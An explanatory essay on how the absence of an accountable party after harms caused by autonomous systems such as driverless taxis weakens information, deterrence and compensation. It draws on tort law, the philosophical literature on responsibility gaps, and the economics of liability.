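# What Safety Information and Deterrence Are Lost When No Person Is Accountable

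## What an accountable party does, and how one can be missing

An accountable party is a person or organisation that others can require to explain a harm and to bear consequences for it. After a road accident this is usually a driver, and after a botched operation a surgeon or a hospital. Accountability is less clear when a machine acts without a person steering it, because the harm may trace back to software whose makers neither intended nor foresaw it. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than twenty years about whether it is fair to hold anyone responsible in such cases. If nobody has to answer for a harm, people may also have less reason to be careful, and facts that somebody would have had to disclose may remain undisclosed.

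Suppose a driverless taxi turns right at dusk, cuts across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's hip. The cause is a fault in the software that tracks moving objects. When a cyclist passes behind a parked van, the software stops tracking her and needs more than a second to start a new track. Nobody at the company that built and runs the taxis knows about the fault yet.

In one version of the story, the cyclist can sue that company, a regulator can question its staff, and a court can fine it. In the other version, the car, the street and the fault are the same, but there is no one to sue, question or fine. The first version has five things that the second may well lack.

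- A preserved log. The cyclist's lawyer writes to the company within days, and a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason not to delete evidence. With no lawsuit in prospect, the car overwrites its sensor data after a month because storage costs money.
- An investigation. The company's lawyers need to know whether they will lose, so engineers replay the log and find the fault. Otherwise that is a week of engineering time that nobody has to spend.
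- A report. The regulator demands an account of the crash, and other companies with similar software can read it.
- A repair. Every further broken hip would cost the company money, and probably more money now that it knows about the fault.
- A payment. The company or its insurer covers the surgery and the lost wages. Without an accountable party the cyclist falls back on her own insurance or on the state.

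In practice, a company with no legal exposure might still investigate, out of decency or because it wants passengers, and one facing a lawsuit might repair the fault quietly and fight to keep the log out of court.

### Liability, blame and the law of torts

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused to others. Blame is moral criticism. They often go together, but either can occur alone. For example, a court can order a company to pay for harm that nobody blames it for.

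Tort law allows injured people to sue those who harmed them for compensation. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists at least three purposes: to compensate the injured, to deter harmful conduct and to punish wrongdoers. Deterrence here means the extra care people take because they expect to face consequences if they cause harm.

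The most common route is negligence, which makes a defendant liable only for failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused it. Even then, defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated. The injured cyclist would therefore have to show, with evidence held mostly on the company's own computers, that the company tested its tracking software less carefully than a reasonable company would have and that collisions like hers were a foreseeable result.

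Strict liability applies even to a defendant who was not careless. Its best-known form is product liability, under which the seller of a defective product pays for the injuries the product causes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plaintiff generally still has to prove that the defendant was a commercial seller of the product, that the product was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. The cyclist might have trouble proving a sale, since the taxi company runs its own cars. One reason courts give for strict liability is that a business can often bear or insure against such a loss more easily than the injured consumer can, and this reason applies equally to a business that did nothing wrong.

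An employer may also be liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work. Under this rule, which lawyers call *respondeat superior*, the cyclist does not have to sue an individual engineer of modest means.

### What accountability is good for

Accountability gives people an incentive to take care, because they may face consequences if they are careless. It also produces information, since somebody has to keep records, answer questions and write down what happened. And it satisfies the wish for retribution, the feeling that a wrongdoer ought to suffer. It matters which of these functions an arrangement keeps, because it can keep some without the others.

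Producing information is central to the account of accountability that the public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave in 2007, though it is missing from the usual list of tort law's purposes. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) quotes his description of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". The threat of consequences presumably makes the questions hard to ignore. Bovens also thought that accountability makes institutions work better, because it gives administrators information about their own performance and forces them to reflect on it.

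Retribution is the function that autonomous machines threaten most directly. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher describes a mismatch in which people want retribution but no one is a fitting target for it. A legislature can make whomever it likes pay for a robot's misconduct, but it cannot make an innocent person deserve punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, drawing on Danaher, warn that frustrated people may then look for a scapegoat.

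Compensation is a fourth function, and it can be provided without the other three. A fund financed by a levy on every driverless car could pay for the cyclist's surgery within weeks, without anyone determining who was at fault, and the software would still lose track of cyclists behind vans. Reliable payment to victims therefore does not by itself show that anyone has become more careful or learned anything.

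Incentives and information can even conflict. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main way for tort law to govern advanced AI, yet he expects the prospect of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A memo recording that a system is dangerous helps engineers fix it but also gives future plaintiffs evidence against the developer. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact is inadequate for this field and "in certain respects perverse" without regulation that checks developers beforehand.

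### Four ways to have nobody

A legislature can deliberately remove the accountable party by granting immunity. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in 2026, would give conditional immunity to developers of frontier models, which it defines as AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. These developers would not be liable for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human had committed it. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must generally have published a safety protocol and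 a report summarising its test results.

Under such a rule, a developer who was merely careless would owe nothing. Anat Lior, a law professor interviewed in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), called the bar very low and said that intent would be very hard to prove. OpenAI backed the bill, saying that its approach reduces serious risks while still letting people and businesses have the technology, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill still produces some information, because it requires the developer to publish documents. But the developer writes them itself, before anything has gone wrong, and may redact trade secrets. The bill also gives an injured person no way to question the developer afterwards. The taxi crash would fall far below the bill's thresholds.

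The bill has not become law. The Illinois General Assembly's record of *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May. Some members of Congress want to increase liability instead. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October on Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. In the same month, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, arguing that companies would do more to prevent harm if they faced liability.

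An accountable party can also exist in law but be useless in practice because it is bankrupt, owes more than it owns, or is an anonymous operator nobody can trace.

Responsibility can also be spread across so many people that no one carries enough of it to be blamed. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate it with an automated car. A driver operates the car with help from one manufacturer's system, which uses digital components from a second company, machine learning from a third and data from many other drivers. Separate agencies set the technical standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Each of these parties may have contributed something small to a crash, and each can blame the others. Bureaucracies and corporations were producing harms with no identifiable culprit long before AI. Employer liability is a partial answer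 because it gives the victim one organisation to pursue, but it helps less when the contributors belong to many different organisations.

Finally, a negligence claim fails if everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway because nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. It is unclear how often this will happen with AI. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare points out that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, so the general unpredictability of AI does not excuse them. But *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the ALI Adviser that gathers legal scholarship on the subject, notes that the opacity of AI decisions has led many tort scholars to think negligence or a product defect will ordinarily be infeasible to prove. A victim who cannot prove that a developer was careless is in much the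 same position as one harmed by a careful developer. As a partial remedy, Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, courts should let the case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have focused mostly on unforeseeable harm. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is the usual starting point. It argues from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so control, and responsibility with it, passes from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

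This scheme fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was, and uses both to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the fatal decision drew on data the vehicle gathered after landing. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power, starts galloping around the flat, and injures a child. A system that learns by trial and error must sometimes make mistakes, so its designer has to allow them. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it does. Society can either do without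 such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face the gap.

The weak point is the step from "nobody could predict this mistake" to "nobody is responsible for it". A taxi company may not know which cyclists its cars will hit but still know that they will hit some. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge as no help in assigning responsibility, because it does not guarantee against errors. That seems too quick. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company's manager can fairly be blamed for knowingly putting a vehicle on public roads without being able to predict its behaviour well enough. Matthias himself allows, in another footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than his examples suggest, but it remains, because a company can test thoroughly and warn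 honestly and still injure someone.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that the single term hides several problems. They distinguish four gaps, which the taxi crash can illustrate.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might look after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame fairly, given what that person intended, knew and controlled | Every engineer did competent work, and none could have predicted the lost track |
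| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The engineers cannot tell the cyclist why the car failed to stop |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | The licensing agency relied on a contractor's private software and cannot say why it judged the taxis safe |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to meet it | A manager sincerely believes that the safety of cyclists is somebody else's job |

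The two accountability gaps are mainly losses of information. The culpability gap concerns retribution and incentives. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect designers, operators and regulators to try less hard for safety if they can all legitimately escape blame. This conjecture is plausible, but they offer no measurements for it. Active responsibility, unlike the other kinds, is about what people ought to do before anything goes wrong.

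Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, calls the existing concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two narrower concepts, one for the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and one for the misallocation of control. Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but think they are harmless as long as the machines cause fewer injuries.

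A moral gap need not be a legal one. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves moral blame for what an autonomous system did, from a liability gap, in which nobody has to compensate the victim. Strict liability can close the liability gap and leave the responsibility gap open. If the law makes the taxi company pay for every cyclist its cars injure, an injured cyclist can sue the company even if every engineer was blameless. Conversely, under a rule like the Illinois bill, a careless developer could deserve a great deal of blame and owe nothing.

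Strict liability would probably preserve much of the incentive to take care, since a company that pays for every injury saves money by preventing the ones that are cheap to prevent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting it to solve the whole problem. A rich company may pay for injuries instead of preventing them, and liability does not cover risky conduct that has caused no provable harm. If the taxis had already lost track of forty other cyclists behind parked vans and happened to miss them all, the company would owe nothing for those near misses, and nobody outside it would have grounds to ask about them.

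## The argument that lower expected harm is enough

Some philosophers think that having nobody to blame for injuries is no reason to ban driverless taxis. Their argument compares the expected harm from driverless taxis with that from human drivers, where expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. If driverless taxis injure fewer cyclists than human drivers do, a city that bans them because nobody answers for the remaining injuries accepts more injuries in order to have someone to blame.

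- The system causes less expected harm than the people it would replace.
- It would be unfair to blame anyone for the harm that remains.
- The absence of blame does not itself injure anyone.
- Therefore people should use the system.

Several philosophers defend parts of this argument, though perhaps none would accept all of it. Whether a system causes less harm than people do is mostly a statistical question, and the philosophical dispute is about the two premises on blame.

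### How much risk is tolerable

Much of the debate has been about weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds nobody suitable to charge in this case. The designers could not predict what the machine would do because they built it to learn, the commander could not control it after launch, and the machine itself cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that fighting a just war requires someone who can bear responsibility for the deaths, and he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

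Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think this excuses the humans too readily. A militia leader who arms children is responsible for the people they kill, even though a child has some capacity to decide. An adult who lets a learner take the car out alone is negligent. Officers who send out a half-competent machine are in the same position.

Simpson and Müller accept that machines may sometimes kill people without anyone being to blame, and they use a bridge to explain how. An engineer has to build the bridge to a required standard, an inspector has to check it, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. If the engineer puts too much sand in the concrete and the bridge falls, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, nobody did anything wrong, because the money needed to make it strong enough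 for that flood could do more good elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. It depends on what the system costs to build, how valuable it is, how much harm its failures are likely to do and who would suffer that harm. Nobody is to blame for a failure beyond the tolerance level, because nobody had a duty to prevent it.

For some products, a single failure is no evidence about whether they meet the required standard. Mefloquine, a malaria drug, makes some patients hallucinate. If the acceptable rate is one patient in a thousand, someone has to count the hallucinations among everyone who takes the drug to tell whether it meets that standard. The company that sells it may still owe a hallucinating patient compensation, even if it is blameless. Driverless taxis are more like the drug than the bridge. One broken hip does not show that they are too dangerous,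 so someone has to collect data on injuries and miles driven. Simpson and Müller think public authorities have a moral duty to do this kind of work.

Simpson and Müller also hold that a lower total of deaths is not enough. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. They add policies G and H to Lenman's E and F.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
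|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | Zero for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Simpson and Müller reject policy F, even though it would cause fewer deaths than policy E, because it makes a million people five times likelier to die so that the rest can be safer. They compare the use of robot soldiers to policy G. The country that owns the robots no longer risks its own soldiers, civilians on the other side are safer than they would be facing a human army, and nobody is worse off. Policy H would share the gain equally, but that is not possible with robots. The comparison with G holds only if the robots lower the risk to those civilians, so Simpson and Müller make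 this a condition of using them.

Driverless taxis could reduce total harm and still fail this condition. They might save many of their own passengers but be worse than human drivers at detecting cyclists behind parked vans. Overall deaths would fall, as they do under policy F, while cyclists would face a greater risk than before.

Simpson and Müller add that the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. A company that could repair the tracking fault but never looks for it does not meet that standard, however well its cars compare with human drivers. They also grant, in a footnote, that a legal demand for complete reliability may create incentives that do much to prevent unjust deaths. So although they argue that a killing can be blameless, they offer little support for running a system that nobody is accountable for.

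### When a responsibility gap is welcome

Other philosophers think it can be good that nobody is responsible. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, starts from choices in which moral obligations conflict and every option leaves one unmet. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, has a duty to both. She may calculate that the younger patient would gain more years of life and still feel that she has wronged the older one.

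According to Danaher, people cope with such choices by persuading themselves that nothing tragic has happened, by handing the decision to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. The doctor who makes the choice herself may face harsh blame, even though no option was clearly right. If she hands it over, someone else bears the distress. The legal site Jotwell's review of the article gives the example of content moderators, who look at traumatising posts so that other users don't have to.

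A machine could make such decisions without suffering. This brings people relief only if they don't trace each decision back to whoever installed the machine, so Danaher thinks they should sometimes leave the responsibility gap open. His argument covers only tragic choices, and he would delegate them only to systems that people have good reason to trust. He also worries that people who delegate too much will lose the habit of moral judgement.

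One objection is that companies will use machines to avoid responsibility for what they have done. Danaher cites Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its recommendation system when critics found that it had helped advertisers place antisemitic advertisements. He answers that people should openly discuss whether a decision really is tragic before they delegate it. If the machine then does serious and unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without making any individual liable. Such a fund would have the same limitation as a levy on driverless cars, which would compensate the cyclist without correcting the tracking fault.

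Danaher's argument does not apply to the taxi crash, because the crash did not involve a tragic choice. The taxi lost track of a cyclist, and better software would have protected her without sacrificing anyone else. Most injuries caused by driverless cars are probably of this kind.

*The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) makes a broader case that does not depend on dilemmas. Its example is a government choosing whether officials or an AI system should decide who qualifies for financial aid. The two are about equally accurate, and both sometimes wrongly deny poor people money they are owed. An official who makes such a mistake is responsible for a wrong. That is bad for the official, who may face sanctions or a guilty conscience.

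Munch and colleagues think that being responsible for a wrong is bad for a person even without those consequences. They ask the reader to imagine being the parent of Anna, who is in hospital after a fight with Dora. One of them started the fight and the other only defended herself, but nobody will ever know who attacked whom. A parent should still hope that Anna was not the attacker. If that is right, a government that automates its decisions protects its officials from something bad, and the applicants fare no worse.

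Munch and colleagues claim only that this is one consideration among others, and it depends heavily on assuming that officials and machines are equally accurate. In a footnote they list reasons for wanting to know who was responsible for a bad decision: to punish the right person, avoid similar mistakes, compensate the victims and give them an explanation. If it is easier to learn from the mistakes of an identifiable official, officials might start out as accurate as the machine and then become more accurate. The machine could instead improve faster than the officials, since a programmer can correct every copy of a program at once, but only after hearing about the mistake.

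### Sparrow and List

Sparrow's underlying reason for insisting that someone be responsible is respect. If nobody can answer for an enemy soldier's death, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, replies that there are other ways to show respect, such as monuments or a minute's silence. He adds that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might require autonomous weapons.

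Sparrow later conceded part of the point in *Robots and respect* (2016). He accepted that if these weapons are merely a means for commanders to kill, the charge of disrespect rests essentially on convention. He still thought the charge was enough to justify a ban. That position seems hard to defend if the weapons spare civilians, since conventions can change.

The philosopher Christian List proposes a condition that has more to do with safety. Munch and colleagues quote his 2021 view that society should permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if "structures are in place" to ensure that they, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. List thinks that some AI systems could bear a kind of responsibility, much as organised groups can, but his proposal does not depend on this. For the taxis, the representative could be the operating company, if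 it has enough money or insurance to pay claims and a duty to answer questions.

List can accept that the taxis are safer than human drivers and still insist on this condition. But insisting on it delays the taxis wherever no suitable structure exists, and human drivers go on injuring people while legislators set one up.

### What blame is for

Whether the absence of blame harms anyone depends on what blame is for. On a retributive view, wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, so if nobody deserves blame for a crash, withholding it wrongs nobody. People may still want retribution, a mismatch that Danaher named the retribution gap in 2016. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) describes Danaher's concern that the public relies on the law to manage this desire and may lose trust in the law when there is nobody to punish.

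Such frustration can also arise without a machine. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) mentions the Exxon Valdez oil spill, in which the individuals involved arguably bore too little responsibility, even taken together, to account for all the harm. Königs is unsympathetic to the retributive desire and finds it odd to wish for more blameworthy people just so that others can have the satisfaction of blaming them.

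Forward-looking theories, such as those of Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart, instead justify blame by its effects on conduct. On this view, people who expect to be blamed for carelessness will be careless less often. Daniel Dennett made a similar case for punishment. He argued that most people are rational enough for the threat to deter them, and that no other arrangement does as well at limiting both wrongdoing and the cost of enforcement.

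Critics objected that this treats blame as mere reward and punishment. Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer developed a richer account in which other people's resentment or gratitude makes a person more sensitive to moral reasons. Suppose an engineer's colleagues blame her for skipping a test. On the simpler theory, she runs the test next time to avoid being blamed again. She also comes to understand, on Vargas and McGeer's account, why she owes it to cyclists to run the test.

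If any of these theories is right, the premise that a lack of blame injures nobody is doubtful, because blame for one crash may prevent another. Blame can do this even though the taxi can't respond to resentment, as long as the company's managers do. Gogoshin accepts the aim of encouraging responsible behaviour but thinks that existing practices of blame do a good deal of harm, that better alternatives exist, and that AI does not threaten the aim. The premise might still hold on this view, but only if the alternatives keep people careful.

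The standard objection to forward-looking theories, which justify blame by its effects, is that they could also justify blaming the innocent. In the textbook example, a sheriff has an innocent man hanged to prevent a riot. Similarly, suppose a company publicly disgraces an engineer who did nothing wrong, and every other engineer becomes more careful as a result. These theories seem to justify the disgrace.

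Defenders usually reply that the effects have to justify the general practice of blaming people, and that a practice of punishing the innocent would do badly by that standard, because people have less reason to take care if they may be punished anyway. This reply is fairly good, but it leaves room for some rough justice, as Dennett admits. He would not try to work out how far people have made themselves what they are, and would hold them responsible "within limits we take care not to examine too closely".

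This problem arises in practice with automated vehicles. Danaher cites Elish's idea of "moral crumple zones", in which the human user of an automated driving system takes the blame for a crash, though she had no say in the system's design, while the people who own and control the technology avoid it. Blaming her might calm the public and make other users more alert, but the software would still lose track of cyclists behind vans. Judged only by its effects, blame does more good when it falls on someone who could have prevented the harm.

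### Königs on incentives

Königs addresses the worry that responsibility gaps remove incentives to be careful. Sparrow had warned of "disastrous consequences" for the conduct of war if nobody can identify those responsible for war crimes, and others have extended this to civilian machines. Königs distinguishes three things that might discourage carelessness: blame, a moral duty to pay for the damage, and punishment. The worry is that imposing any of these in a responsibility gap would be unjust, so programmers, manufacturers and operators could be careless with impunity.

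Königs's reply depends on when gaps can occur. He counts only cases in which the system's autonomy is why nobody is responsible. He imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle alone and sends it out. She cannot predict its behaviour precisely, and she does not try to anticipate or reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. Although the vehicle was autonomous, she is plainly to blame, and she would be more to blame if she had known that the risk was high or had wanted to hurt someone. Königs infers that gaps can arise only where the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. He calls this the plausibility constraint.

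If the constraint holds, the people who most need deterring are never in a gap. It is fair to blame careless engineers, make them pay and punish them, so they have a reason to be careful. Königs adds that even if autonomy did somehow make careless people blameless, it might still be fair to charge them for the damage or punish them to deter others.

He also uses the constraint to challenge those who believe in gaps. They must either maintain that autonomy excuses even careless people, which he finds extremely implausible, or accept the constraint and specify which gaps remain. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that there are any gaps. On their view, some harms are blameless, and blame for the others falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators and the like. They would ask instead whether the machine's level of risk is morally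 acceptable.

Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, is not convinced. Part of his objection is about what the words mean. He argues that a responsibility gap that is not a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had anticipated this, and would say that there are no gaps if "gap" has to mean a problematic absence of responsibility. Champagne would count that as progress, so this part of their disagreement seems to matter little.

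Champagne also objects to Königs's demand that engineers foresee and limit harm. He thinks that by definition nobody can do this for a truly autonomous machine. Once it is released, nothing its makers did caused its particular decisions, so he thinks it is a mistake to call them careless. This reasoning would excuse even a company that released such a machine without testing it, which would be careless by any ordinary standard. Statistical knowledge matters here as it did against Matthias, and a company can measure in testing how often its software loses track of cyclists. Champagne himself says that people can refrain from releasing such robots, or demand beforehand that someone answer for them. Königs's argument therefore succeeds as a reply to the claim that autonomy excuses everybody.

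### Telling careful from careless

Königs's reply is weak because, as he says himself, it concerns the sanctions people may *justly* face, not the ones they actually face, and only the latter deter anyone. A manager deciding whether to pay for another month of testing will want to know how likely anyone is to find out if the tests are skipped. Suppose that skipping them saves the company an amount *S*, that proven carelessness would cost it a penalty *P*, and that the probability of proof is *q*. The company should expect to lose money by skipping the tests only if *q* × *P* is greater than *S*. Königs's argument shows that *P* can be just, but it doesn't establish how large *q* is, and if *q* is close to zero the penalty has little effect.

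Suppose two companies' taxis each break a cyclist's hip. The careful company replayed thousands of recorded journeys before launch, searched them for lost tracks and repaired every fault it found, but missed one. The careless company saw the lost tracks in testing and launched anyway to meet a deadline. The two crashes look the same to a witness, but the companies' internal test results, bug reports and messages about the launch date show the difference.

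On Königs's account, the careful company's crash might fall into a responsibility gap, but the careless company's does not. Someone has to investigate to tell the two apart, and the careless company has an incentive not to cooperate. Unless it has a duty to keep its records and hand them over, it can appear to have been careful. A court could conclude after an inquiry that blaming anyone for a particular crash would be unfair, but that conclusion cannot justify skipping the inquiry.

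Königs comes close to this point at the end of his article. He concedes that it is hard to say how much care an engineer owes when the technology is new and unpredictable, and that society will hold some people more responsible than they deserve and others less. He calls the difficulty epistemic, because a responsible person exists but others may fail to identify her or judge her correctly. He adds that the same difficulty arises without AI, though it may be worse with AI. This is reasonable, but it does not restore the incentive to be careful. A careless company that nobody can show to be careless is as free from sanctions as one in a genuine gap. Undeserved blame also weakens the incentive, because a company gains less from being careful if it expects to be condemned anyway.

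Published critics have made part of this objection. Veluwenkamp thinks his concept of an "epistemic responsibility gap", the difficulty of identifying who is to blame, can help guide the oversight of artificial agents. Champagne says that the evidence people normally have for calling a robot's manufacturer negligent is a malfunction that causes harm. He argues that the accusation fails if nobody can link the malfunction to what the manufacturer did or intended, but he does not ask who should have to supply evidence of that link. The claim that Königs's reply works only if someone has a duty to disclose the facts is an inference from his concession, and Champagne does not draw it.

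Defenders of Königs could try to avoid the problem through strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the company was careless. Or they could follow Simpson and Müller and have a regulator examine the testing before launch, when the company has no crash to hide. Both remedies are plausible, and both bring back an accountable party. Under strict liability the company has to pay the cyclist, and under prior inspection it has to show its test results to an official who can refuse it a licence.

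## How liability is supposed to make people careful

Economists are more interested in how the prospect of paying the injured cyclist affects the taxi company beforehand than in the payment itself. Their theory shows how strongly this prospect motivates the company to find and repair the tracking fault, and when that incentive fails, which is fairly often.

### The Hand formula

The usual economic test of reasonable care comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a US appeals court decision about a barge. Its attendant was ashore when a tug's crew accidentally set it adrift, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless to leave nobody aboard. He compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident without it, *P*, times the resulting loss, *L*. Omitting the precaution is negligent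 if *B* < *P* × *L*. (*P* is a probability here, not the penalty it stood for earlier.)

Suppose repairing the tracking fault costs the taxi company $8 million and prevents ten injuries over the life of the fleet, each causing $1 million in harm. The expected loss without the repair is $10 million, so skipping it is negligent. A second sensor on every car would cost another $12 million and prevent only four more injuries. The company may leave it out, and those four people will have no negligence claim. This is roughly Simpson and Müller's tolerance level, expressed in dollars.

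### Care and activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two liability rules, assuming that courts can tell who took due care, that the legal system costs nothing to run, and that everyone cares only about average gains and losses. A company then picks the level of care that minimises what it spends on care plus what it expects to pay victims. The socially best level minimises the cost of care plus the cost of injuries, whoever pays.

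Suppose the taxis would injure 30 people if the company took neither precaution.

| Company's choice | Cost of care | Injuries | Company's total cost under strict liability | Company's total cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither precaution | $0 | 30 | $30 million | $30 million |
| Repair only | $8 million | 20 | $28 million | $8 million |
| Repair and second sensor | $20 million | 16 | $36 million | $20 million |

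The company makes the repair and skips the sensor under both rules. Under strict liability it bears the full cost of its choice, so the cheapest option for the company is also the cheapest for society. Under negligence it makes the repair because that frees it from paying anyone, and the remaining 20 victims bear their own losses.

A court also needs less information under strict liability than under negligence. To apply the negligence rule correctly, it has to know what the repair would have cost and how many injuries it would have prevented, and the company holds most of that evidence. Under a pure rule of strict liability, the company can weigh the cost against the injuries itself, and the court only has to establish that the car caused the injury and how bad the injury was.

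Shavell's other result is about how much people engage in a risky activity. If the repaired taxis provide 10 million rides, the 20 remaining injuries cost $2 per ride. Under strict liability, fares rise by $2, and people who value the ride at less than the new fare walk or stay home. Under negligence, the fare doesn't include the $2, so there are too many rides and too many injuries.

Victims can reduce risk as well. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, a careless cyclist gets no compensation, so she has reason to take care but not to cycle less. Shavell proves that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can get both sides' activity levels right, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss.

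The effect on activity could even be harmful if driverless and human-driven taxis face different rules. If driverless taxis are under strict liability and human drivers are under negligence, only the driverless fare includes the cost of injuries that happen without negligence. Some passengers will then choose a human driver to save money, even if human drivers injure more people per ride. Applying strict liability to both would solve this, but outside product liability, American courts generally reserve it for activities that are dangerous and uncommon, and driving is very common. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts should stop requiring the activity to be uncommon.

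### When the company pays only some of the time

The example so far assumes that the company pays whenever the law says it should. Under strict liability, a company that always pays avoids $10 million in damages by making the $8 million repair, so it makes the repair. If it pays for only half of the injuries, the repair saves only $5 million in damages, and letting the injuries continue is cheaper. The company breaks even on the repair when its chance of having to pay is 80 percent, because 80 percent of $10 million is $8 million.

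Under a negligence rule, a lower chance of having to pay can be enough to justify the repair. In Shavell's model, a careless company owes money to all 30 victims and a careful one owes nothing, so the repair is worthwhile once the chance of paying exceeds about 27 percent. In practice, a plaintiff must also prove that the carelessness caused her injury, and 20 of the 30 would have been injured even with the repair. If courts could identify those 20, a careless company would owe money only to the other 10, and the break-even chance would be 80 percent again.

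The real chance can be far lower. *Does Tort Deter?* (Van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) reports that only 2 to 3 percent of patients injured by medical negligence file a claim. The figure comes from a 2011 review by Kachalia and Mello and appears to originate in two American studies that compared hospital records with malpractice claims.

For *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000) had nurses and doctors review 14,700 hospital records from 1992. The reviewers found 161 injuries caused by negligence, only four of which (2.5 percent) had led to a claim. Earlier, Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) found eight claims among 280 patients injured by negligence in New York in 1984, or 2.9 percent of those patients (1.5 percent after weighting).

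These estimates are old, and they are rough because they rest on so few claims. The Utah and Colorado data are compatible with any rate from 0.1 to 4.9 percent. In England, the National Audit Office more recently estimated that 4 percent of harmed patients claim, according to *Understanding the factors that shape patient choices in bringing a claim*. That estimate covers harmed patients generally, not only those harmed by negligence.

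At a claim rate of 2.5 percent, the $8 million repair would save the taxi company only $250,000 under strict liability and at most $750,000 under negligence. The company would probably face more claims than a hospital does, since a cyclist knows that a car hit her, while a patient may not be able to tell a medical injury from her illness. But the cyclist may still not sue. Studdert and colleagues found that patients who were injured by negligence and did not claim were disproportionately old and poor. They suggest that lawyers who work for a share of the award prefer clients who have lost earnings.

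Claims against careful doctors also weaken the incentive to take care. Reviewers found no negligence in 14 of the 18 claims that Studdert and colleagues matched to their records. Liability encourages care only to the extent that care lowers the chance of having to pay, so it gives little incentive to a doctor who expects to be sued whatever she does.

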